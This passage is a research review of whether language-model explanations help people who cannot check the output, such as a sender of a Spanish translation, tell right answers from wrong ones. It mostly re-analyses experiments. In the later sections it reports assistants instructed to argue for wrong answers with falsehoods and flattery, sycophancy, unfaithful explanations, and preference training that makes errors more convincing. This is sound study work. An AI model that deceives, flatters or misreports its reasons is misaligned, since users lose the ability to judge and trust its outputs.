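The flat accuracy is informative because most of the predictions were right. If people had relied on both right and wrong predictions ten percentage points more often, they would have gained about seven points of accuracy from the right ones and lost three from the wrong ones. An exploratory chart by Marusich and colleagues suggests that the gain did not appear because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. But overall reliance may have risen only a few points, and the study could easily have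 missed the small gain in accuracy that would follow.

Participants also saw the correct answer after every case, but this evidently did not teach them which explanations to ignore. Senders might learn more from such feedback, because whether a student passes depends on many things that no explanation could reveal.

### A claim about false trust

Palod and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the sender's situation, because participants mostly could not check the answers themselves. They gave high school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. DeepSeek R1, a language model, had answered half of the problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each right judgement.

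The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- a one-sided explanation, by a model instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong;
- the reasoning trace, which is the long text that DeepSeek R1 generated before answering;
- a short summary of that trace;
- arguments for and against the answer.

The gap in the table is acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong ones. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

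| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and they report in the introduction that these significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their table, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that those participants knew too little to tell a right answer from a wrong one. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some information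 for judging the answers.

People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with either the summary or arguments for and against than with the answer alone, although the paper describes arguments for and against as the only condition with both effects. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers practically unchanged, so the gap between the two was as wide as with arguments for and against.

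The claim about persuasion fits the one-sided explanation best, since people who saw one accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% among people who saw the answer alone. But those figures are 58 wrong answers accepted out of 100 and 52 out of 96. (The percentages fit 24 people in the answer-alone group, not 25.) Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points either way, so one-sided explanations could have made people considerably more likely to accept wrong answers, or somewhat less likely.

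The statistical tests do not settle this either. Palod and colleagues compare the other four conditions only with arguments for and against, so no test compares a one-sided explanation, a trace or a summary with the answer alone. Their regression finds that people were significantly more accurate with arguments for and against than with the answer alone, but a simpler calculation in the same appendix gives a range of −2.6 to 17 points for that advantage, which includes zero. The regression's margin of error is also suspiciously small, because it is narrower than it would be if each judgement had come from a different person.

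Participants also rated how well they knew each problem. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, 57.0% with the summary and 58.9% with the trace. Participants were most like monolingual users on these problems, and every kind of explanation apparently helped them a little. The introduction recommends arguments for and against for people who are not confident they can solve a problem, but that format worked best only on problems people thought they might solve with more time.

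Arguments against an answer can also be empty. In the paper's example, the answer to a calculus problem is correct, and the argument against it is mostly a list of possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, that the solution doesn't contain. A sender who read that a translator might have confused two verb forms couldn't tell whether it had, and could end up doubting every message.

The experiment provides weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and no good evidence that they made people worse at it. One-sided explanations still deserve suspicion, because participants rated them helpful most often (83% of the time) but judged answers slightly more accurately with the trace, which they rated helpful only 56.5% of the time.

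### Law-school questions and shape puzzles

The most favourable result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 80 science and engineering students answered ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and were paid for each correct answer. All four groups of students saw ChatGPT-5's predicted answers, which were right for six of the ten questions. One group also saw an LLM explanation, another saw a human expert's explanation, and a third saw the model's estimated probability for each option.

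| What came with the prediction | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

LLM explanations helped students use correct predictions without making them more likely to be misled by wrong ones. Students' accuracy was 24 points higher than with the prediction alone, a clearly significant gain even with 20 students in each group. The expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from Bansal's study, helped much less, so an explanation's author and style evidently matter.

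"Recovery" means that a student rejected the wrong prediction and chose the right answer. The recovery rate does not show how often students accepted wrong predictions, because some may have rejected one and then chosen another wrong option. Acceptance was at most 52.5% with LLM explanations and at most 72.5% without an explanation, and the true rates could be closer together. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to solve the question rather than noticing the model's error. The researchers have published the students' individual responses, so anyone could calculate the acceptance rates.

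The statistics for recovery are less certain than those for accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for both, which suggests a copying error, and they report follow-up comparisons only for accuracy. The difference in recovery is between 38 wrong predictions out of 80 with LLM explanations and 22 out of 80 without explanations.

Students with LLM explanations also did better than the model, which scored 60%. Bansal and colleagues were looking for this kind of joint success. However, the researchers in the student study deliberately included questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong, so the model was easier to beat than on an ordinary test. The study also had no group without AI help.

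The same team got a different result with puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. Students who saw a prediction with an LLM explanation agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones, the lowest rate in any group with AI help. Students who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The differences in recovery were not quite statistically significant, and no additional information significantly improved accuracy over the prediction alone.

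In another experiment with these puzzles, explanations raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. The 27 students answered first, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw a written explanation or a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the prediction but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

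### Something the reader can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help in some tasks and not in others because they help only when people can use them to verify the answer, according to the summary by Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*.

The reasoning behind this is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and the model can write an explanation that seems convincing for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation is then no evidence at all, and an answer that comes with one is still as likely to be wrong as right. If readers can find the flaw in half of the convincing explanations for wrong answers, only 45% of the wrong answers still seem convincing. The odds that a convincing answer is right become

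90% / 45% = 2 to 1.

Explanations help readers judge a model's answers only through the flaws that readers can find in them. Better writing does not help readers if it improves the explanations of right and wrong answers equally.

Most of the results fit this account. No reader could tell from a table of facts and a paragraph of argument whether a student had passed, and explanations did not improve accuracy on that task. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, in a language the students taking part could read, so they could check each step of an explanation against the text.

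In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Only three questions had such explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

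The exam problems are harder to reconcile with the argument. Palod and colleagues chose people who could not verify the answers, but explanations seemed to help even on problems that participants said they could not solve. Participants may have been able to check a line of algebra without being able to solve the whole problem. They may also have used rougher clues. They accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly when they found a reasoning trace unhelpful, compared with 86.7% and 55.8% when they found it helpful. They may have taken a confusing trace as a sign that something had gone wrong, but a model instructed to defend the answer would probably have removed the confusion.

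The argument is therefore more convincing in a weaker form. An explanation can help people who cannot verify the answer if they can check part of the explanation, and if that part tends to be wrong when the answer is wrong. A true but irrelevant remark, such as the one about the polite "vaya" in the clinic message, does not meet the second condition.

The theory can also become circular, because whenever explanations improve decisions, a supporter can say they must have been checkable. To test it properly, researchers would have one group of people look for errors in the explanations, then see whether the explanations this group could check also improved a second group's decisions.

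Lim and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first half of that test. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reading, and show its reasoning in six formats. All the final answers were correct, but the researchers planted one mistake in some of the reasoning and asked fifty people to look for mistakes. The experiment therefore measures how well people find errors in an explanation, not how often they accept wrong answers.

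| Format of the reasoning | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, with little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

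People found nearly all the errors when the reasoning was a plain list of steps. They found far fewer when the model first set out a plan, even though that format was slightly more popular. These results come from few judgments, because each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study. For instance, the false-alarm rate is consistent with two out of 26 for plain steps and five out of 24 for smaller problems.

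The results still suggest that people can check an explanation well if its steps are simple, the evidence is in front of them and they are told to look for flaws. But all the final answers in this study were correct, so finding a flaw in an explanation is not always a reason to reject the answer. A sender could mistakenly hold back a good translation because one sentence of its explanation was wrong.

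### What checking costs

A checkable explanation is no use if nobody checks it. Lim and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the view that people verify an answer only when the effort is low enough. A simplified version of this trade-off, not taken from either paper, is that checking pays when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the explanation is wrong, L is the loss that a check would prevent in that case, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one explanation in ten is wrong, and following a wrong one costs the sender an hour of sorting things out. A check then saves her six minutes on average. It is worth spending two minutes with a dictionary but not 15 minutes on the phone to a bilingual friend.

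In a similar measurement by Kim and colleagues, participants opened at least one source only about a quarter of the time when sources were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Those who opened a source spent 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who did not. When Theta's answer was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may account for only part of this difference.

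Participants received the same payment whether they were right or wrong, so they had little to gain from checking. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people talked through similar questions while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time. Having to explain their thinking may have given them a reason to check, although the studies also differed in other ways.

The effort of checking explanations may also be part of why they worked for law-school questions but not for shape puzzles. Students could compare a written argument directly with a written question. For the puzzles, they had to turn a description back into positions and shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest took extra mental effort. But the puzzle explanations may also have been worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them and sometimes needed help counting the shapes, while the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the law-school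 questions.

This trade-off gives users less reason to check explanations as models improve. If only one explanation in 50 is wrong, a check saves the sender little more than a minute on average, so even checking a dictionary is no longer worth her time. She makes fewer mistakes overall, but because she checks less, she is more likely to follow an explanation when it is wrong. The question-answering experiments probably overstate how carefully people would check in ordinary use, because 30% to 50% of the answers in them were wrong.

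### What carries over to translation

The sender can check whether an explanation describes her English correctly, look up a single Spanish word, or confirm that a number is missing, but she cannot judge claims about Spanish grammar or tone, or about how her neighbour would understand a phrase. Someone bilingual could judge those claims, but if she asked them, she would hardly need the explanation. She may also underestimate the value of checking, because a translation error would mainly harm her neighbour.

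If Fok and Weld are right, explanations should therefore help her little. But participants in Ki and colleagues' experiment held back more bad translations after reading explanations, and only slightly more good ones. Knowing a few words of Spanish may have helped them, but there is another likely reason.

In most of the question-answering studies, the explanation defended an answer that participants could already see, and the comparison groups saw the same answer without the explanation. A translation doesn't include a judgment of its quality, so an LLM explanation adds one. If that judgment is right more often than the guess of someone sending the translation, the sender gains by following it even without being able to check it. The judgment could help in this way without any explanation.

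The studies of other tasks give little reason to expect explanations of translations to be useless, but they suggest that the sender will often be unable to tell a right explanation from a wrong one, and that well-written reasons may make her more confident in both. Ki and colleagues could not separate these effects because nobody in their experiment saw the model's opinion without its reasons. Adding a group that saw only "safe to share" or "needs review" from the same model would show how useful the opinion is on its own, and whether the reasons help people question it or only make them more likely to believe it.

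## Why a wrong explanation can convince

A sender who knows no Spanish can judge an explanation only by how it is written and by how earlier explanations turned out. Both can mislead her, because people tend to become more confident as explanations get longer, even when the answers are no more accurate, and they rarely find out afterwards that an explanation was wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these effects with quiz questions and puzzles, so applying them to explanations of translations is an inference, although some translation studies suggest the same.

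### More words, more confidence

A language model often has some information about how likely its answer is to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of that information reaches people who read the model's explanations. The researchers showed each of 301 Americans a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice exam questions or 40 trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants could not see the model's confidence. For exam questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

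The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means perfect ability. The table shows the scores for the 122 participants who read ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
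|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. On the exam questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so people would probably be less overconfident with an ordinary mix of questions.

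The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in the confidence they expressed. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest were bare statements of about nine words that gave no reasons, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident after short explanations than after bare statements, and most confident after long ones. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

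The reasons therefore made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the task was probably harder because the researchers varied the stated confidence independently of the model's real confidence. Participants often read "I am sure" before an answer for which the model's real confidence was low.

People were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that expresses its confidence accurately by keeping only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's real confidence. These ratings reflected the models' accuracy more closely and separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings made with ordinary explanations.

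A wrong explanation can convince users partly because ordinary explanations don't state how confident the model is. A model might assign a probability of only 60% to the clinic message being accurate and still write "The translation is accurate and natural," the same sentence the sender would read if the probability were 99%.

Making explanations as short as possible may not help either. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers left the analysis intact but made the conclusion wrong. They sorted the answers into three groups by length, from 42 to 150 words. The table converts the researchers' estimates of how often participants judged correctly into acceptance rates.

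| Length of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% |

Only the medium-length answers gave people much help in telling right from wrong. Friedman and colleagues suggest that such answers give readers enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them. But each question had an answer of only one length, and the seven wrong answers averaged just over two per length, so the medium group may have contained the easiest mistakes to spot. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the rate of correctly rejecting a wrong answer runs from 13% to 42% for short answers and from 36% to 71% for medium ones.

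For translation, the kind of error matters more than the ideal length. Some participants noticed that the conclusion contradicted the sound analysis before it, but many others accepted the conclusion. An explanation of the clinic message could contain the same kind of contradiction, with a correct definition of "si" as "if" followed by a verdict that the translation is accurate. The sender could catch this without knowing Spanish if she compared the reason with the verdict.

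Nobody appears to have varied the length of explanations for monolingual users. The explanations in Ki and colleagues' experiment averaged 46 words, which would put them near the short end of the range in Friedman and colleagues' study.

### Tidying up the evidence of a mistake

Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study suggested that people forgive a misleading translation more easily than a clumsy one. Good writing may likewise make people more forgiving of a misleading explanation. When a model has made a mistake, its explanation may contain a contradiction, an inconsistent figure or a missing step that an attentive reader can notice. Better writing can remove these clues without correcting the mistake.

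Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They collected answers to arithmetic word problems from three small language models, each with a justification, meaning the reasoning the user sees. A language model then rewrote every justification in three styles without changing the final answer. The professional version used formal, consistent wording, the structured version had numbered steps, and the simplified version cut repetition. Three other language models judged whether each answer was correct.

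All three styles made mistakes harder to catch. Among the wrong answers that are hard to spot without a justification, raters correctly rejected an average of 50% with the original wording, 39% with the professional version, 38% with the structured one and 35% with the simplified one. The rate fell for every model and every style. Since the answers stayed the same, the difference must come from the rewriting, but the rewriting model may have dropped or repaired a faulty step as well as changing the style.

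The effect of polish did not carry over reliably to harder mathematics or to factual questions, where the changes were small and went in both directions. The result for numbered steps also conflicts with the study by Lim and colleagues, in which people found nearly all planted errors in a plain list of steps. Those people were looking for a faulty step, whereas the language models had to judge the answer immediately.

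For the clinic message, a rambling explanation might translate the Spanish as "do not go if you have difficulty breathing" before concluding that the translation is correct. A shorter, smoother explanation might give only the conclusion. The sender would probably find the shorter one more professional, but it would omit the English wording that was her only chance to notice the problem.

### What training does to wrong answers

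Developers train models partly on people's preferences between responses. If people prefer explanations that sound right, this training could make a model's errors more convincing. Zhu and colleagues tested the idea with a measure they call balanced verifiability.

A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the justification. Together with whether the answer really is correct, this puts every answer into one of four groups:

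| | Rater wrong without the justification | Rater right without the justification |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | v_FP | v_TN |
| **Answer is right** | v_FN | v_TP |

Each entry is the share of answers in that group that a rater judges correctly with the justification. The measure is their average:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4.

Someone who believes every justification scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right answers, so their average score is 0.5 regardless of how often the model is right.

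Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through their training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good responses, and preference training then teaches it to favour responses like those that judges preferred. The researchers conclude that training raised accuracy considerably but left verifiability stagnant. The most striking change was in Tulu's v_FP on the arithmetic test, which fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after preference training, so raters caught fewer of the hard-to-spot wrong answers.

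The full results are more mixed. Both models had higher verifiability at the end of training than before it on all four tests. On the arithmetic test, verifiability peaked after fine-tuning and then slipped, but on the other three it rose again with preference training. v_FP fell in six of the eight series and rose slightly in the other two, and the fall from 0.717 to 0.602 was the largest.

The averages over both models and all four tests, calculated from the paper's appendix, show what changed:

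| Share judged correctly with the justification | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, hard to spot (v_FP) | 55.4% | 51.7% |
| Wrong answers, easy to spot (v_TN) | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| Right answers, hard to recognise (v_FN) | 51.2% | 62.5% |
| Right answers, easy to recognise (v_TP) | 87.8% | 89.5% |

Raters' acceptance rose by about 6.5 points for right answers and 4 points for wrong ones, when the two groups of each are weighted equally. Preference training therefore seems to have made justifications more convincing overall, and slightly more so for right answers. This conclusion is milder than the paper's, but it still means that a sender would believe more of the mistakes.

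Even this may overstate the effect of the writing. A better model gets fewer questions wrong, and the ones it still misses are probably harder. Preference training cut Tulu's error rate on the arithmetic test from 34% to 18%, so the raters judged a different set of mistakes before and after. Sorting answers by how raters judge them without a justification only partly corrects for this difference.

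The same problem affects the comparison between weak and strong models. On a broad test of academic knowledge, raters caught 47.9% of OLMo's hard-to-spot wrong answers and 84.4% of its easy ones. For the much more accurate DeepSeek-V3, they caught 5.2% of the hard ones and 27.5% of the easy ones. DeepSeek-V3's remaining mistakes may be more convincing because of how it writes, or because the raters are also language models and would make the same mistakes. Strong models are not always less verifiable. Llama 4 Maverick got 90.3% of the competition mathematics questions right and had the highest verifiability of the seven models on that test.

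Another difficulty is that the language models used as raters could write out some reasoning before giving a verdict when they saw no justification, but had to answer at once when they saw one. They may therefore have missed some of the easy mistakes because they couldn't reason first, not because the justification was persuasive.

Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it came closest to human judgements in a check with 19 university students. Each student judged eight answers to mathematics problems with a justification and eight without. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Those percentages fit 127 and 123 correct judgements out of 152, a difference too small to show that justifications did harm. The students had to pass a mathematics test to take part and could judge most answers unaided, so they are a poor stand-in for someone who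 reads no Spanish.

The language models were more like her when they had to judge an answer immediately. They were right 55.0% of the time without a justification and 84.8% with one. Justifications can evidently help a reader a great deal when she has little other information, which fits Ki and colleagues' finding that explanations helped their participants. But such a reader is also the least able to notice when a justification is wrong.

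### Two ways to expose an error

Zhu and colleagues improved verifiability by adding information to the justification. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the response with several others to the same question, looks for disagreements, and rewrites the justification so that doubtful steps read as doubtful. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on the two mathematics tests. It did not help consistently with factual questions, and it lowered v_bal by 0.069 for Tulu on one set.

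For factual questions, the method was oracle-rephrase, in which a model splits the justification into separate claims and a stronger model checks each one. The rewritten justification visibly flags any claim that is false or that the checker could not verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086.

Explanations of translations are closer to the factual questions. Whether "dificultad para respirar" means trouble breathing is a fact about Spanish, and several runs of the same model could all get it wrong. Oracle-rephrase would therefore be the more natural choice, but the sender couldn't check anything herself and would have to trust the model that adds the notes, as well as the explanation and the translation.

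The researchers also rewrote only the least confident responses to sound unsure, but this was no better than making all of them sound unsure, and usually changed v_bal by less than 0.02. Their explanation is that a model's confidence often doesn't indicate whether it is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had found that matching the wording to the model's confidence did help. They used human raters and chose questions that covered the whole range of confidence, so there was more variation for the wording to convey. Whether honest expressions of doubt would help a sender depends on whether a model's confidence in its judgement of a translation tracks how often that judgement is right, which neither study tested.

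### False explanations and unfaithful ones

Even a model that gives a true reason may have reached its judgement for some other reason. An explanation is false if it is wrong about the translation. It is unfaithful if it misreports what produced the model's output. These faults can occur separately, as four invented cases for the clinic message show:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The model rejects the translation because "si" means "if", and gives that reason. | The model rejects the translation because the prompt called the software unreliable, but gives the meaning of "si" as its reason. |
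| **False** | The model takes "si" to mean "unless", approves the translation, and gives that reason. | The model approves the translation because the sender seems eager to send it, but gives the supposed meaning "unless" as its reason. |

A true explanation serves the sender best, even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. If she learns that "si" means "if", she can hold the message back. A faithful report that the model took "si" to mean "unless" would still lead her to send her neighbour dangerous advice.

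Unfaithful explanations, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer, are common enough to worry researchers. Zhu and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They also cite research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to favour responses that match what a user already believes. A sender who writes "This looks fine, doesn't it?" might therefore get false reassurance, supported by reasons that played no part in the model's answer.

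Many systems are not designed to give faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect how the output was produced. In the exam-question experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model chose an answer and then explained it in response to a second request. Nothing ensured that the explanation matched what had produced the choice. xTower explains xCOMET's error marks without access to the reasons for them, and its explanations sometimes made clear that the marked words were correct, contradicting xCOMET.

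Faithfulness can still matter to the sender indirectly, because an unfaithful explanation weakens one of the few checks she has. Suppose the model rejects a translation and gives a reason that concerns one word, and she finds in a dictionary that the claim about the word is wrong. If that reason produced the verdict, she has good grounds to doubt the verdict too. If something else produced it, disproving the stated reason tells her much less about whether the verdict is right.

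This cause of over-trust has so far only been inferred for translation. To test it directly, researchers would need to establish why a model judged a translation as it did and whether its explanation was true, then compare how people responded.

### Four wrong answers in a row

People might learn to distrust explanations after a few bad ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using an assistant they had instructed to argue for particular answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with the assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with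 the participant.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. The assistant that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation, compared with 95% for the one that had always been right. The 61% doesn't measure how often students followed bad advice, because the assistant's final answer was right for about half of them. Participants were also very unsure about the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

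Participants' trust in the assistant fell much further than their reliance on it. They rated the reliability of the always-wrong assistant at 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still took its final advice. In a second experiment without feedback, the assistant persuaded 88% to 90% of participants, regardless of what it had argued before.

The third experiment gives a clearer picture of over-reliance. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. On the final question, which participants had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, the assistant always supported the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw a single line giving its answer with no reason. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

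| Assistant's first four answers | Feedback after each | Conversation | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| All right | No | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Feedback protected people from an assistant that was always wrong. Without feedback, nearly half of those who talked to it abandoned an answer that they had been almost certain of. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so a bad record did not make the assistant more persuasive.)

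The first row of the table may matter most for translation, because a modern model is much more likely to have a good record than a consistently bad one. Participants who had confirmed that the assistant was right four times were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong. Their trust was reasonable, since someone with no other information should rely on an adviser with a perfect record. But these participants knew the right answer, and two-thirds of them gave it up.

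A sender would seldom get feedback, because her neighbour would have no reason to complain about a fluent error. If the explanation falsely criticised a good translation and she held it back, she would never learn that it was safe to send. Visitors in the museum study got such feedback, but only about translations. Nobody seems to have tested whether monolingual users learn to distrust explanations.

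### Arguments that work for either side

Some participants saw only the assistant's answer, without reasons, so they help to show what the reasons add. The arguments clearly did harm on the final question in the third experiment, where the assistant was always wrong. After a conversation, 42% of participants followed it, compared with 17% of those who saw only an answer.

In the first four rounds, among participants without feedback who disagreed with the assistant, conversations persuaded 81% when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. Answers alone persuaded 25% and 32%. Conversations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but especially right ones. This suggests that people can sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one, although the comparison is exploratory and the assistant that argued for right answers had also been right in every earlier round.

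People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones depended on how confident they already were. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and estimated that right answers persuaded people about 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones when people had been 90% confident, but only about one point more often when they had been 50% confident. In the first experiment, where average confidence on the last question was 21%, the assistant persuaded 82% of people when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

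The sender usually has no firm opinion about the Spanish. If the pattern holds for translation, true and false criticisms would persuade her about equally often. Knowing a few words of Spanish might give her some basis for resisting a criticism, as it may have done for Ki and colleagues' participants.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

The assistants in these experiments were told to persuade participants and allowed to state falsehoods. They made false claims in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer, and in 7% of those in which they argued for a right one. A model that explains a translation is ordinarily trying to assess the translation, and may express doubt or correct itself when a user asks a question. An honest mistake would therefore probably be less persuasive than these experiments suggest. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers,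 so they had little reason to resist persuasion.

Some persuasive techniques had little to do with the question. The assistant was more likely to succeed if it flattered the participant in its first message, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. But an explanation of a translation could flatter in a similar way, by praising the sender's message as clear and considerate before wrongly approving the Spanish.

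People could not tell deception from error. In the first experiment, participants who had encountered the always-wrong assistant thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The difference would matter to a sender because a model that makes occasional mistakes may still give other explanations worth following, but if someone has set it up to reassure her, even a long record of correct explanations would be no reason to believe the next one.

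## Giving users something to check

A sender who has only an explanation has nothing to check it against. Some designs show evidence beside the explanation or in its place. Others ask people for their own decision first, add a warning or mark doubtful words, to make them think before they accept advice. Nearly all the tests of these designs used fact-checking, quizzes and puzzles, where participants could at least read the material.

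### Passages instead of a verdict

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had based them on Wikipedia and worded them to fool readers. Each group of 16 participants saw one of the following:

- the claim alone;
- the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, about 1,900 words in all;
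- a short explanation by GPT-3.5 of whether the claim was true, based on those paragraphs;
- one GPT-3.5 argument that the claim was true and another that it was false;
- the paragraphs and the explanation together.

The explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People who read them were right 74% of the time, about the same as people who read the paragraphs (73%) and well above those who saw only the claim (59%). Explanation readers needed 1.0 minute per claim, and paragraph readers needed 2.5. But the explanations and the paragraphs worked very differently on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

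| What people saw | Their accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Their accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When an explanation was wrong, people followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help. Showing people arguments for both sides removed that harm, but they then made more mistakes on the claims GPT-3.5 had got right.

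Which design leads to the most right decisions depends on how often the model is right. If q is the share of explanations with the right verdict, people's expected accuracy is 0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) with a plain explanation and 0.73q + 0.56(1 − q) with one that gives both sides. The plain explanation is better than the two-sided one when q is above 0.6, and better than paragraphs of evidence when q is above about 0.7. A good current model would probably exceed both thresholds on many tasks, so if people reacted to it in the same way, a plain explanation would be the best of the three on average. Paragraphs of evidence would still be the better choice where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a good output, as with medical advice.

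People shown both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim. The paper's introduction says that showing both significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the explanation alone, but the test in its results section was not significant (p = 0.15). People shown only the paragraphs did better on these claims (54% against 43%), so the explanation may have misled some readers who also had the evidence. Each of these figures is based on only about 70 judgments.

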